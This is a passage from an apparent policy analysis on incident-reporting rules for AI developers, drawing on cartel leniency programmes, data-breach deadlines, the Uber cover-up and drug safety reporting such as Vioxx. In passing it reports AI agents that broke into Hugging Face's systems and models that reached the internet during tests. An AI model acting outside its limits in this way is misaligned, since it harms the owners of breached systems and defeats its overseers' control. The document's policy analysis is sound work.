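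The real effect is less clear. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found mixed views among the people it consulted for *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011). The 2004 law also raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to ten, so either change could have caused any increase in confessions. In April 2008, the European Commission proposed making it easier for victims to claim compensation. Gärtner and Zhou ended their sample at that date because they thought the proposal might change firms' decisions to confess.

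Compensation is likely to be a larger share of the cost for an AI developer. In the earlier cost model, disclosing costs 10 on day 0 and 30 on day 30, including a fine of 6 in each case. If a regulator waives the fine for developers that report, disclosing on day 0 becomes the cheaper choice once the chance of discovery is above 4/35, or 11 per cent, down from 29 per cent. On day 30, the waiver lowers the threshold only from 55 per cent to 44, because most of the cost by then is harm to other people.

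### Whether leniency works

Nobody can count the cartels that have escaped detection, so researchers infer the effects of leniency from the ones that authorities catch. If a new leniency programme makes existing cartels easier to find, discoveries should jump at first. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer to find.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in all American indictments and information reports (another kind of formal charge) over a 20-year span that included the 1993 reform. According to Borrell and colleagues' summary, discoveries peaked after the reform and then fell. Miller concluded that the data were consistent with better detection and better deterrence. The initial jump makes the later fall stronger evidence of deterrence, since a fall alone could just mean that cartels had learned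 to hide. But a comparison over time cannot easily separate the effect of the new leniency policy from that of the huge fines introduced in the same decade.

Borrell and colleagues tried to get around this problem by using two programmes that began at different times. Cartels affecting trade between EU countries could use the Commission's programme from 1996, while purely Spanish ones had to wait until Spain introduced its own in 2008. Across 227 cases, detected cartels that were exposed to a programme had lasted about twice as long as those that were not in the short run, and roughly half as long in the long run. Theory predicts the short-run result, because a good programme makes the weakest cartels break up at once, leaving the hardier, older ones for authorities to catch. The shorter durations in the long run suggest that cartels had become harder to sustain. Borrell and colleagues acknowledge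 that they cannot tell whether leniency helps the toughest undetected cartels to survive.

Another study, by Steffen Brenner, found no such benefit from the Commission's 1996 programme. That programme did not guarantee full immunity, so the result fits Hammond's view that an uncertain pardon is not worth much.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because researchers can see every agreement their subjects make. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009) found that fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because subjects accepted fines to punish partners who cheated. Adding leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable, perhaps because members expected worse treatment if an agreement broke down.

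*Trust and Deterrence*, a later experiment by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, separated the fear of investigators from the fear of partners. When the first to report received immunity, a high fine deterred cartels strongly even if the chance of outside detection was zero, because subjects feared that their partners would report them. Without leniency, the chance of detection and the expected fine mattered most. The subjects played for modest stakes and none of them could go to prison, but the result is good evidence that distrust among partners can substitute for detection by investigators.

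Applications seem to have fallen after the early success. Competition Policy International (2019) published several articles on a perceived decline, and by 2022 practitioners were describing a years-long downward trend in the United States. Winston & Strawn's *Leniency Notice* (2022) described a similar drop in European enforcement as the background to new guidance from the Commission.

The causes of the decline are disputed. Fewer firms may be forming cartels, which would be a success. The remaining cartels may be better at hiding, or the threat of lawsuits may now outweigh the value of immunity. Authorities may also have grown used to waiting for applicants and cut back their own investigations, a danger the economist Joseph Harrington pointed out in 2008. The promptness rule could have made the decline worse, but it cannot have started it, because people were already debating the decline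 three years before the rule existed. All of these explanations are hard to test because the Division keeps even the dates of applications confidential. A regulator that wants to know whether its AI reporting rule works should publish yearly counts of reports from the start.

### Racing without a partner

A developer that loses control of a model normally has no co-conspirator, and unlike a price-fixer, it may not know that it has anything to confess. Without a co-conspirator, the column of the payoff table in which B confesses disappears, and the developer weighs what it would lose by disclosing against the chance of being found out. The experiments suggest that this greatly weakens the incentive to confess, because first-only immunity worked mainly by making each conspirator fear that its partner would confess first.

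However, staff, testers, victims and other developers may know about an incident, as the Irregular incidents showed. A regulator could borrow one condition from the 1993 policy and waive the fine only if it has not already heard about the incident from another source. The developer would then risk losing the waiver each day it waited, because one of these others could report first, much as a rival cartel member could.

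The incentive to report first would be weaker than in a cartel. An executive who has fixed prices calls the Division to stay out of prison, but an engineer who noticed a strange log entry needs no immunity and may lose their job for reporting it. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office suggested letting people who report cartels sue employers who retaliate, and Congress passed such a law in 2020. Engineers would need at least as much protection.

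Giving immunity only to the first developer to report would be a mistake. The members of a cartel have committed one offence together, and each can prove the others' guilt. But the four developers that used Irregular had separate incidents with a common cause, and three of them learned about theirs from Irregular. If only the first to report had received immunity, it might have gone to whichever company Irregular happened to contact first. Worse, a developer that had found a fault would have had a reason to keep it from its competitors until it had filed its own report, when they needed the warning to stop their tests.

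First-only immunity also has a limit that disappears when there is just one wrongdoer. In a cartel of five, one firm goes free and the other four are punished, so the rule still deters firms from forming cartels. A developer acting alone has no accomplices to report first, so the same rule would pardon it every time it reported before anyone else did, however careless its testing had been. Even in cartel cases, economists have worried that generous leniency could encourage the offence by reducing the expected penalty. Loss of control is usually an accident, so developers are less likely to plan incidents around the pardon than to spend too little on preventing them. A partial reduction in the penalty would be safer, as would immunity that covers the failure to contain the model but not reckless disregard of earlier warnings.

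The marker is the part of the system that would need the least change. A developer could give its name, state that it has evidence that one of its models acted outside its limits, and say roughly what kind of system was involved and when. OpenAI could have written that much after the alert of 27 June. But antitrust officials often keep a confession secret so that they can surprise the other cartel members, and customers may keep overpaying in the meantime. The owner of a breached server cannot wait that long, so a developer that knows who the owner is should have to send them the same short notice.

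## Data breaches: fixed deadlines and the Uber cover-up

A data breach occurs when someone gets hold of personal or confidential information without permission, or when its holder loses it. The people whose records are involved usually can't tell that a breach has happened, so legislators have made companies tell them. California's law, the first general one of its kind, took effect in 2003, and every American state now has one. Many of these laws required notice "without unreasonable delay", leaving companies to decide what was reasonable. Lawmakers have gradually replaced that phrase with fixed deadlines. At the start of 2026, California gave companies 30 days to tell residents.

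Breach laws mostly order companies to come forward and punish them if they don't, whereas cartel leniency rewards firms for doing so. Breach laws also put the duty on the company that lost the data, which is usually the victim of a crime. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a breach law would mainly have started a deadline for Hugging Face. The deadlines are still useful to study because regulators have years of experience with companies trying to delay them.

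### Four deadlines

| Rule | Trigger | Who must be told | Time allowed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Awareness of a breach that may put people at risk | Data protection regulator | 72 hours | In force, with a longer deadline under negotiation |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Awareness of a significant incident | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month for the final report | In force, with changes to reporting channels under negotiation |
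| US securities rule | The company decides that an incident is material | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days | In force in April, when banks asked for its repeal |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Reasonable belief that a serious incident has occurred | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet binding |

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline may soon change. The European Commission has proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring notice only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk, according to CMS's *The EU’s digital omnibus*. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, also backed 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

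The American infrastructure rule has taken much longer. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, and CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the detailed regulations. CISA sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it remained on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

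CIRCIA gives companies that report more protection than the other three do. Under the 2022 Act, government agencies generally cannot base enforcement on information they obtained solely from a company's report, and nobody can use the report as evidence in court. A company that stays silent until CISA subpoenas it loses much of this protection, because CISA may pass what it learns to prosecutors. The Act doesn't protect the underlying facts, so customers can still sue over the breach with evidence from elsewhere. It also wouldn't have kept the figure of 80 losses of control out of California's complaint against OpenAI, because OpenAI gave that figure to the state directly.

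European law is less generous to companies that report breaches. Under the GDPR, a regulator setting a fine must consider whether the company reported the breach, but the regulation does not promise a lower fine. Germany goes further and bars authorities from using a breach notice to fine the company that sent it, unless the company agrees. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability.

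### Putting off the trigger

A company largely controls when a 72-hour deadline begins. If it takes six weeks to establish that someone stole personal data and reports two days later, it can say that it met the deadline. A company that established the theft in one day and reported on the fifth would be late, even though its customers heard more than five weeks earlier.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, tried to limit this in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). Under the guidelines, a company is aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before that point, but the guidelines set no fixed time limit. It must also have systems that can quickly establish whether a breach has happened, so it cannot simply avoid looking.

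Twitter's case showed how much can depend on the date from which a deadline is counted. On 26 December 2018 a contractor received a report of a bug that had made some users' private tweets public. Lawyers at the American parent company concluded on 3 January that this might be a reportable breach. Staff then skipped a step in the company's incident procedure, and the data protection officer of the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users, did not learn of the bug until 7 January. The subsidiary notified the Irish regulator the next day.

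Twitter took one day to report the breach if the count starts on 7 January, or five if it starts on 3 January. Ireland's Data Protection Commission ruled in December 2020 that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000. This is a sensible way to treat the engineer's puzzlement and the postponed briefing, because a company gets time to understand what it has found but no extra time when its own staff fail to pass on the news.

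23andMe, a genetic testing company, had several chances to become aware of its data breach. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office found in 2025 that an attacker began trying stolen passwords on customers' accounts in April 2023. The company looked into some unauthorised activity in July and dismissed a claim of mass data theft in August as a hoax. It began a full investigation only in October, after an employee saw the data for sale on Reddit. The Office fined it £2.31 million. California filed its suit over 23andMe in 2026, after the company had filed for bankruptcy. A large penalty is less of a threat to a bankrupt company because other creditors are also waiting for money.

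An extra 24 hours to report would have made almost no difference to 23andMe's customers, because about six months passed before the company understood what had happened. The proposed change to the GDPR's reporting threshold matters more than the longer deadline. If only high-risk breaches are reportable, a company that decides its own breach isn't high-risk doesn't have to tell the regulator. It must still keep an internal record, but the regulator has to know to ask for it.

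The securities rule depends even more on the company's judgement. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the four days start only when the company decides that it is. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected companies to exploit this, so it required them to decide without unreasonable delay. Its example of such a delay was a board committee putting off its meeting on the question. The requirement helps in blatant cases, but investors cannot easily tell whether an investigation is taking a long time because it is difficult or because the company is stalling.

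CIRCIA's "reasonable belief" is a better trigger because an outsider can assess it. An investigator can look at the alerts, emails and log entries that staff had on a given day and judge what a sensible person would have believed. A trigger that depends on when the company reached a conclusion also gives it an incentive to avoid reaching one.

### Reports in stages

Staged reporting removes one of the main excuses for delay, that the company doesn't have the facts yet. Under NIS2, the early warning due within 24 hours need only indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. By 72 hours the company must add a first assessment of the incident's severity. The final report, due a month after that, covers the likely cause and the repairs. If the incident is still ongoing, the company sends a progress report instead.

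The GDPR also lets companies report in phases, and the EDPB expects them to. Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* warns clients that they probably can't delay notice until they finish a risk assessment, because they can do the assessment after notifying the regulator. Under the securities rule, a company that files before it knows the full effects must amend the filing within four business days of learning them, as Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) explains.

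An early warning resembles a cartel marker, but it earns no immunity and only keeps the company from missing the deadline. It also changes the company's later choices, because once a regulator has a dated file, someone will ask what happened next. In the earlier cost model, the warning raises the probability of detection to nearly 1 while disclosing would still do the company fairly little harm.

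Staged reporting doesn't fully solve the trigger problem, because NIS2's 24 hours start when the company becomes aware that an incident is significant, and a company can be slow to recognize that too. But staged reporting does make delay harder to justify, because a company that only has to write three sentences for the first report can't claim to need a month of analysis.

### Uber pays for silence

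In 2014 an intruder obtained the names and driving licence numbers of about 50,000 Uber drivers, and Uber disclosed the breach in early 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into the company's security. The FTC's written demands covered the 2014 breach and any other unauthorised access to personal information. Uber had just hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer, and he helped prepare its answers.

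Sullivan testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, he received an anonymous email saying that hackers had broken in again, and his staff confirmed it. The hackers had found a key to Uber's cloud storage in a private code repository and copied records of about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driving licence numbers. The method was much like the one used in 2014, which would have been embarrassing to explain to the FTC while it was asking whether Uber had fixed its security.

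The hackers wanted money, and in December Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers who report security flaws and normally paid no more than $10,000. Uber also had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data. They signed under false names, then signed again under their real names after Uber's staff identified them in January 2017. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, knew about the breach. According to prosecutors, Sullivan did not tell the Uber lawyers handling the FTC's inquiry, and they later negotiated a settlement without knowing about the breach.

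Each step made the next harder to avoid. Uber could describe the payment as a bounty only if the hackers looked like researchers, and that required a document denying the theft. Uber then had to hide the false record as well as the breach.

Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick as chief executive in late summer 2017 and asked about the incident. Sullivan had his team prepare a summary, then removed the fact that the hackers had taken data. Uber investigated further, fired Sullivan, and disclosed the breach to the FTC and the public on 21 November 2017, a year and a week after the hackers' email.

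In September 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to the 50 states and the District of Columbia, largely because it had not told its drivers about the breach. Nobody can say what a prompt announcement would have cost, but another theft by the same two hackers offers a rough comparison. In December 2016 they stole data from Lynda.com, a training site owned by LinkedIn, and asked for money. LinkedIn did not pay, and Lynda.com told its customers that month. This theft drew far less attention, but Lynda.com was not already under federal investigation, and the data it lost was less sensitive. Prosecutors later argued that a prompt report from Uber might have prevented the hackers' other attacks.

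### When the incident became a crime

In October 2022, a San Francisco jury convicted Sullivan of two crimes, both for what he did after the email. Uber committed no crime by being hacked, nobody was prosecuted for the payment alone, and a company that misses a state's notification deadline usually faces civil penalties.

The first offence was obstructing the FTC's proceeding. Sullivan knew that the agency was investigating Uber's security and had asked about other breaches, but he concealed this one. The second was misprision of a felony, an old and rarely charged offence. It requires knowing that someone has committed a serious crime and taking an active step to conceal it, so silence alone is not enough. The false non-disclosure agreement was such a step. Sullivan's conduct therefore became criminal within weeks, when he went from not reporting the breach to hiding it from the FTC.

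Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. That reasoning would have let any company legalise a data theft retroactively by paying the hackers. The federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected the argument and upheld both convictions in March 2025.

Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the judge sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next such defendant should expect to be jailed. The judge also wondered why Kalanick had not been charged. Many security officers asked the same question, and some concluded that they would take the blame for decisions their superiors had shared. That worry can lead officers to insist on a written decision from the chief executive, which would be useful, or to say less themselves.

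Prosecutors treated the company much more gently. In July 2022 they agreed not to charge Uber, which admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach to the FTC. The prosecutors cited the new management's investigation and disclosure, the settlement with the states, and Uber's help in the case against Sullivan. Uber got substantial credit for a disclosure that was a year late. By the earlier reasoning about the trap, this was good policy, because Khosrowshahi would have had less reason to come forward if prosecutors had promised to charge the company anyway. It also helped that he had no part in the original decision, so he could disclose the breach without confessing to anything.

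AI developers are in a similar position in 2026. If the subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic cover other incidents, an employee who deliberately hides a new loss of control from the investigators may be taking the same risk Sullivan took, even if no AI law required the company to report the incident.

### Whether the rules work

Breach laws are supposed to help people protect themselves, so one test is whether identity theft falls. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared identity theft reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 across states that passed their laws in different years. They found that a law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 per cent on average. An earlier version with fewer years of data had found no statistically significant effect. A modest benefit is plausible, since many thefts have nothing to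 do with breaches and many people ignore notification letters. The data come from victims who complained, and a notification law could prompt more people to complain, which would hide some of the benefit.

*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that American companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share values fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks, and by about 3.6 per cent for the withheld ones. For a company worth $10 billion, those falls equal $70 million and $360 million.

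The figures can't show that concealment makes a breach five times as expensive. If mild attacks always cost 0.7 per cent and severe ones 3.6, and managers disclosed the mild attacks and hid the severe ones, the data would look the same even if investors didn't care who revealed an attack. Amir and colleagues themselves think that managers withhold the more severe attacks. They estimate that managers disclose only when investors already put the chance of an attack at about 40 per cent, which is what the theory of disclosure would predict when investors can't tell these managers' companies from those with nothing to report.

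The sample also omits attacks that never became public, which did not lower the company's share price. Even if concealment explained the whole gap, a manager who cared only about the share price would be weighing a certain loss of 0.7 per cent against a possible loss of 3.6 per cent, and would expect to lose less by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was below 0.7/3.6, or about 19 per cent. The study is therefore stronger evidence that companies hide serious attacks than that hiding them is a mistake.

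There is little good evidence on whether fixed deadlines made companies report breaches faster. Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, companies that reported breaches to the British regulator did so an average of three weeks after discovery, according to Redscan, a security firm that obtained the records. Many of those companies had no general duty to report, so they were probably more forthcoming than the ones that stayed silent, and comparing them with later reporters would be misleading. Time from discovery is also an unreliable measure, because a company under a 72-hour deadline has a reason to give a later date of discovery. A useful study would measure from the date of the intrusion, which investigators can often establish from the logs.

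Companies can also choose which day to announce a breach, as long as they meet the deadline. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, found signs that companies with severe breaches pick days when other news will distract investors. A deadline of four business days gives them far fewer days to choose from than a deadline of several weeks.

### Too many reports, with too little in them

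Businesses object that short deadlines produce reports nobody can use. In the first days, the staff who understand the incident are trying to stop it, and a lawyer who fears a fine for not reporting will report anything. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how companies that commented on CISA's draft rule argued that its definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports. CISA held more public meetings in June 2026, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, looked to them for signs of how the final rule might differ from the draft.

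A few months after the GDPR took effect, a deputy head of the British data protection regulator said that its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week, and that around a third concerned incidents that did not need reporting. By 2024 European regulators were receiving an average of 363 notices a day, according to the law firm DLA Piper, or about 130,000 a year. That figure doesn't show how many were unnecessary, but no regulator can investigate that many breaches. In February 2026 the EU's data protection bodies supported a higher threshold and a longer deadline for reporting breaches.

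Duplicate reports add to the burden. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six European regimes that the proposed reforms would affect, and one attack can fall under several of them. The Commission wants a single European portal where a company reports once. The Council prefers one entry point in each country, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Either would spare companies some work without delaying warnings, so both are better remedies than extending the deadlines.

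A report with few details can still be useful to someone who can compare it with similar reports. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said when the agency launched a more detailed reporting form in November that "one organization's detection is another's protection". If Irregular's clients had each sent a regulator a few lines about a model reaching the internet during a test, an official could have seen the common fault without fully understanding any of the incidents. But if nobody at the regulator reads the reports, companies will have done the work of filing them for nothing.

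The number of reports is easier to control by changing which events must be reported than by changing the deadline. A rule can require immediate notice of events that staff can recognise without much judgement, such as a model logging in to another organisation's system, and a periodic count of the rest. Most of the tens of thousands of episodes that developers were investigating in September would then not need immediate notice. Asking developers to report only what they consider serious would also reduce the number of reports, but it would again give them a reason to delay deciding what is serious.

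The objection is stronger when the first report is public, because a public filing can alert other attackers before the company has repaired the flaw. Banks and securities firms have raised this objection to the SEC's rule, and in April 2026 five trade associations asked the agency to repeal or narrow the rule and to add a safe harbour for companies' cybersecurity forecasts (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The rule allows a delay only in narrow circumstances, such as a threat to national security. Criminals have also noticed the rule. In November 2023, shortly before it took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack.

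Investors may also misread a filing made before anyone knows how bad the incident is. At first, some companies used the item reserved for material incidents to report incidents that weren't material, and SEC staff asked them to use a different item. Greenberg Traurig found that companies increasingly do. A confidential notice to a regulator carries much less of this risk, because an official can wait for a mistaken first report to be corrected, while investors may sell their shares before the correction.

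## Medicines: reports due before cause is proved

Drug regulators don't let a manufacturer wait for proof that its medicine caused a patient's illness before reporting it. The medicine may have had nothing to do with the illness, but finding out can take years, and a manufacturer that could wait would have a respectable reason to say nothing in the meantime. A data-breach deadline starts once a company is aware of a breach or decides that it is material, but a drug company's deadline can start before anyone knows whether the drug did any harm.

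Regulators need these reports because approval trials are too small to reveal a drug's rarer effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If a million people take the drug, it will cause about 100 cases, but they will be scattered among hospitals, and a doctor who sees one may not suspect the drug.

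American law on medicines developed in response to disasters. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without any safety testing, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, in which Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale in 1938, and in 1962 it ordered companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

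### What companies must report

A case becomes reportable once the company knows of an adverse event, a suspected drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. The company doesn't need a diagnosis, a medical record or an opinion about the cause. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international guideline, sets these minimum criteria. It took effect in the EU in March 2026, and the FDA issued its own version the same month.

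How quickly the report is due depends on whether the event is "serious" and whether it is "unexpected". An event is serious if it involves death, immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if the patient might need treatment to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only a milder form. In the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives the rules for drugs on sale, and *IND safety reporting* gives those for drugs still in trials. The European limits below are from PharmaNow, a trade publication.

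| Where | What the company must report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, drug on sale | Serious and unexpected events | 15 days | The company receives the information |
| US, drug on sale | Other events | Every quarter for three years, then every year | The date of approval |
| US, drug in trials | Unexpected reactions that kill or endanger life | 7 days | The company receives the information |
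| US, drug in trials | Other serious and unexpected reactions | 15 days | The company decides that the case qualifies |
| EU, drug on sale | Serious reactions, expected or not | 15 days | Any of the company's staff learn the four facts |
| EU, drug on sale | Non-serious reactions within the EU | 90 days | Any of the company's staff learn the four facts |

The trial rules require some evidence that the drug caused the event, because people in trials are often already ill and many would have got worse anyway. One case is enough for an injury that drugs commonly cause, such as liver damage. If the event is common among such patients, the company must compare those who took the drug with those who did not. It must also report worrying results from animal and laboratory tests, and warn every doctor running a trial of the drug.

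The 15-day deadline in trials has the same weakness as the American securities rule, because the company can put off deciding that a case qualifies. It cannot delay the seven-day deadline for deaths in this way.

### An invented case

On 1 June a nurse tells a drug company's sales representative that "a few patients" on its new arthritis drug have had liver trouble. There is no identifiable patient, so the time limit for reporting does not start, but the company has to follow up.

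On 4 June the nurse calls the company's helpline, which a contractor runs, and describes a 61-year-old woman who went into hospital with liver failure. The contractor now has all four facts. It forgets to tell the company until 9 June, but day zero is still 4 June because the guideline treats contractors acting for the company as part of it. Under this rule, Twitter's reporting period could have started sooner, because its contractor heard about Twitter's privacy bug eight days before the date from which the Irish regulator eventually counted.

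The event is serious because the woman is in hospital. The drug's label warns of raised liver enzymes, a much milder sign of the same problem, so liver failure counts as unexpected. The report is due by 19 June. The company sends it on 12 June without knowing whether the woman also drank heavily or took other medicines.

On 30 June the hospital sends a biopsy result. The company has 15 days, until 15 July, to report it, and this new deadline applies only to the follow-up. If the woman had only had raised enzymes and stayed at home, the company would have included the case in its next quarterly report. If she had then got worse and gone into hospital, the company would have had to report that within 15 days of hearing about it.

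### Why an early report costs little

A company concedes little by sending that first report. When a doctor or patient contacts it unprompted, regulators assume that person suspects the drug, even if they offer no view on the cause. The company therefore can't delay the report by commissioning a study of the cause, and nobody can later accuse it of reporting too hastily.

Under the American regulation, a report is also not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company "need not admit, and may deny" that it did. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2013), the FDA included this rule because it recognised that companies would otherwise hold back reports for fear of prosecution or lawsuits.

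A third advantage is the number of reports. Companies and the public sent the FDA roughly 640,000 in 2013, so customers and investors learn very little about a company from one more. In the earlier cost model, these advantages together keep D, the cost of disclosure, low at the start. By contrast, an AI developer that reports a loss of control in 2026 gets headlines, partly because so few such reports exist.

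The no-admission rule lets a company deny that its report is an admission but, unlike the American cyber-incident law, doesn't keep the report out of court. Under such a rule, California could still have quoted OpenAI's figure of 80 losses of control, though OpenAI could have denied that the figure proved carelessness.

### How many reports are late

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, studied more than 1.6 million reports that the FDA received from manufacturers between January 2004 and June 2014. All were first reports of events subject to the 15-day deadline. They found that 160,383 reports (9.94 per cent) were late, and that a patient had died in 40,464 of the late cases.

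Companies were late with about 12 per cent of reports involving a death and about 9 per cent of other reports, according to Andrews (2015) in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*. They sent 6.4 per cent of the reports involving a death between 16 and 90 days after learning of the event, and almost 6 per cent after more than 90 days. For other reports, the figures were 5.2 per cent and 4 per cent.

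The cost model predicts this pattern, because a death exposes a company to larger claims and more damaging publicity. A more innocent explanation, which Ma and colleagues accept, is that companies may spend extra time verifying a death, though the regulation gives them no discretion to do so, as Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015) notes. A Tufts University researcher quoted by BioPharma Dive warned against putting speed before accuracy. But a company can report on day 15 and correct the details later, which weakens that objection and makes verification a poor excuse for a three-month delay.

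Ma and colleagues think they have underestimated the problem. Companies supply the dates, and the FDA has accused some of them in warning letters of misstating when they received a report or of classifying a serious event as minor. The researchers also couldn't count reports that never arrived. Even so, by their own dates, companies met the deadline about nine times in ten when reporting possible harm from their own products.

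Penalties don't seem to account for that. The FDA can fine companies that report late and, in extreme cases, restrict or withdraw a drug's approval, but it rarely goes that far, according to the Star Tribune. Routine may matter more, because drug companies must have written procedures for handling reports and must keep the records for ten years. A late report therefore usually means someone didn't follow an established process.

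Later work on medical devices, such as insulin pumps, complicates the finding about deaths. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that were due within 30 days. 71 per cent were on time, 13.6 per cent were late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. The headline figure of more than 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline includes those with missing or invalid dates.

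The breakdown published by BMJ Group implies that 7 per cent of the reports of deaths were demonstrably late, compared with 14 per cent of the reports of malfunctions, so device makers were not generally slowest to report deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which could mean that a few companies had large backlogs. If so, a regulator could deal with those companies directly, without changing the rule for everyone else.

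Company deadlines also cover only part of the delay. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from the start of a patient's reaction to the FDA's receipt of a report. For reactions that nobody had yet linked to the drug, the median was about 328 days for telithromycin, an antibiotic, and 173 days for varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. Much of that time probably passed before a doctor or patient suspected the drug. After the FDA issued warnings, the medians fell to 16 and 57 days. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face seems to have had a similar effect, since it prompted Anthropic's search.

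### Vioxx

In 1999 Merck began selling Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that it promoted as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In March 2000 a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 patients, confirmed this. But 20 patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen.

Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so the result could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck publicly favoured the second explanation, which was possible because naproxen affects blood clotting somewhat as aspirin does. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, had written to colleagues on seeing the results that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there".

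Merck reported all 20 heart attacks to the FDA in 2000, but the article about the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November included only 17. Merck said the other three had happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart problems, but doctors who relied on the journal saw a smaller risk than the FDA did. In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck that its marketing played down the danger. The label did not include the heart findings until April 2002, two years after the trial.

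Merck was also testing Vioxx against a placebo in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001 the company analyzed two of these trials and found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on the placebo. In July it sent the FDA a different analysis, which left out many deaths among patients who had stopped taking their pills and showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal published this comparison in 2008, using documents from lawsuits against Merck. Merck denied misleading the FDA.

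The argument over naproxen ended in September 2004, when another trial found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on Vioxx and 26 among those on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September, and its shares fell by more than a quarter that day. Four and a half years had passed since VIGOR, and about 20 million Americans had taken the drug. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, a figure Merck disputed.

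The interpretation of VIGOR was scientifically disputed, and Merck was entitled to argue for its own view. The FDA also had the VIGOR data and left the drug on sale. Omitting heart attacks and not sending the analysis of deaths are harder to defend, because they kept facts from people who could have judged for themselves. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* concludes that the FDA overlooked the dangers of Vioxx in its initial review and that Merck hid them.

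In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits. In 2011 it agreed to pay the US government and states $950 million, and pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. In 2016 it settled with shareholders for $830 million. These sums total about $6.6 billion, which is less than three years' sales of Vioxx at the roughly $2.5 billion a year it was bringing in before the withdrawal. Merck also had large legal bills and lost a drug it might have kept selling to some patients with a strong warning. Still, nobody can be confident that the delay cost Merck more than the delay earned it.

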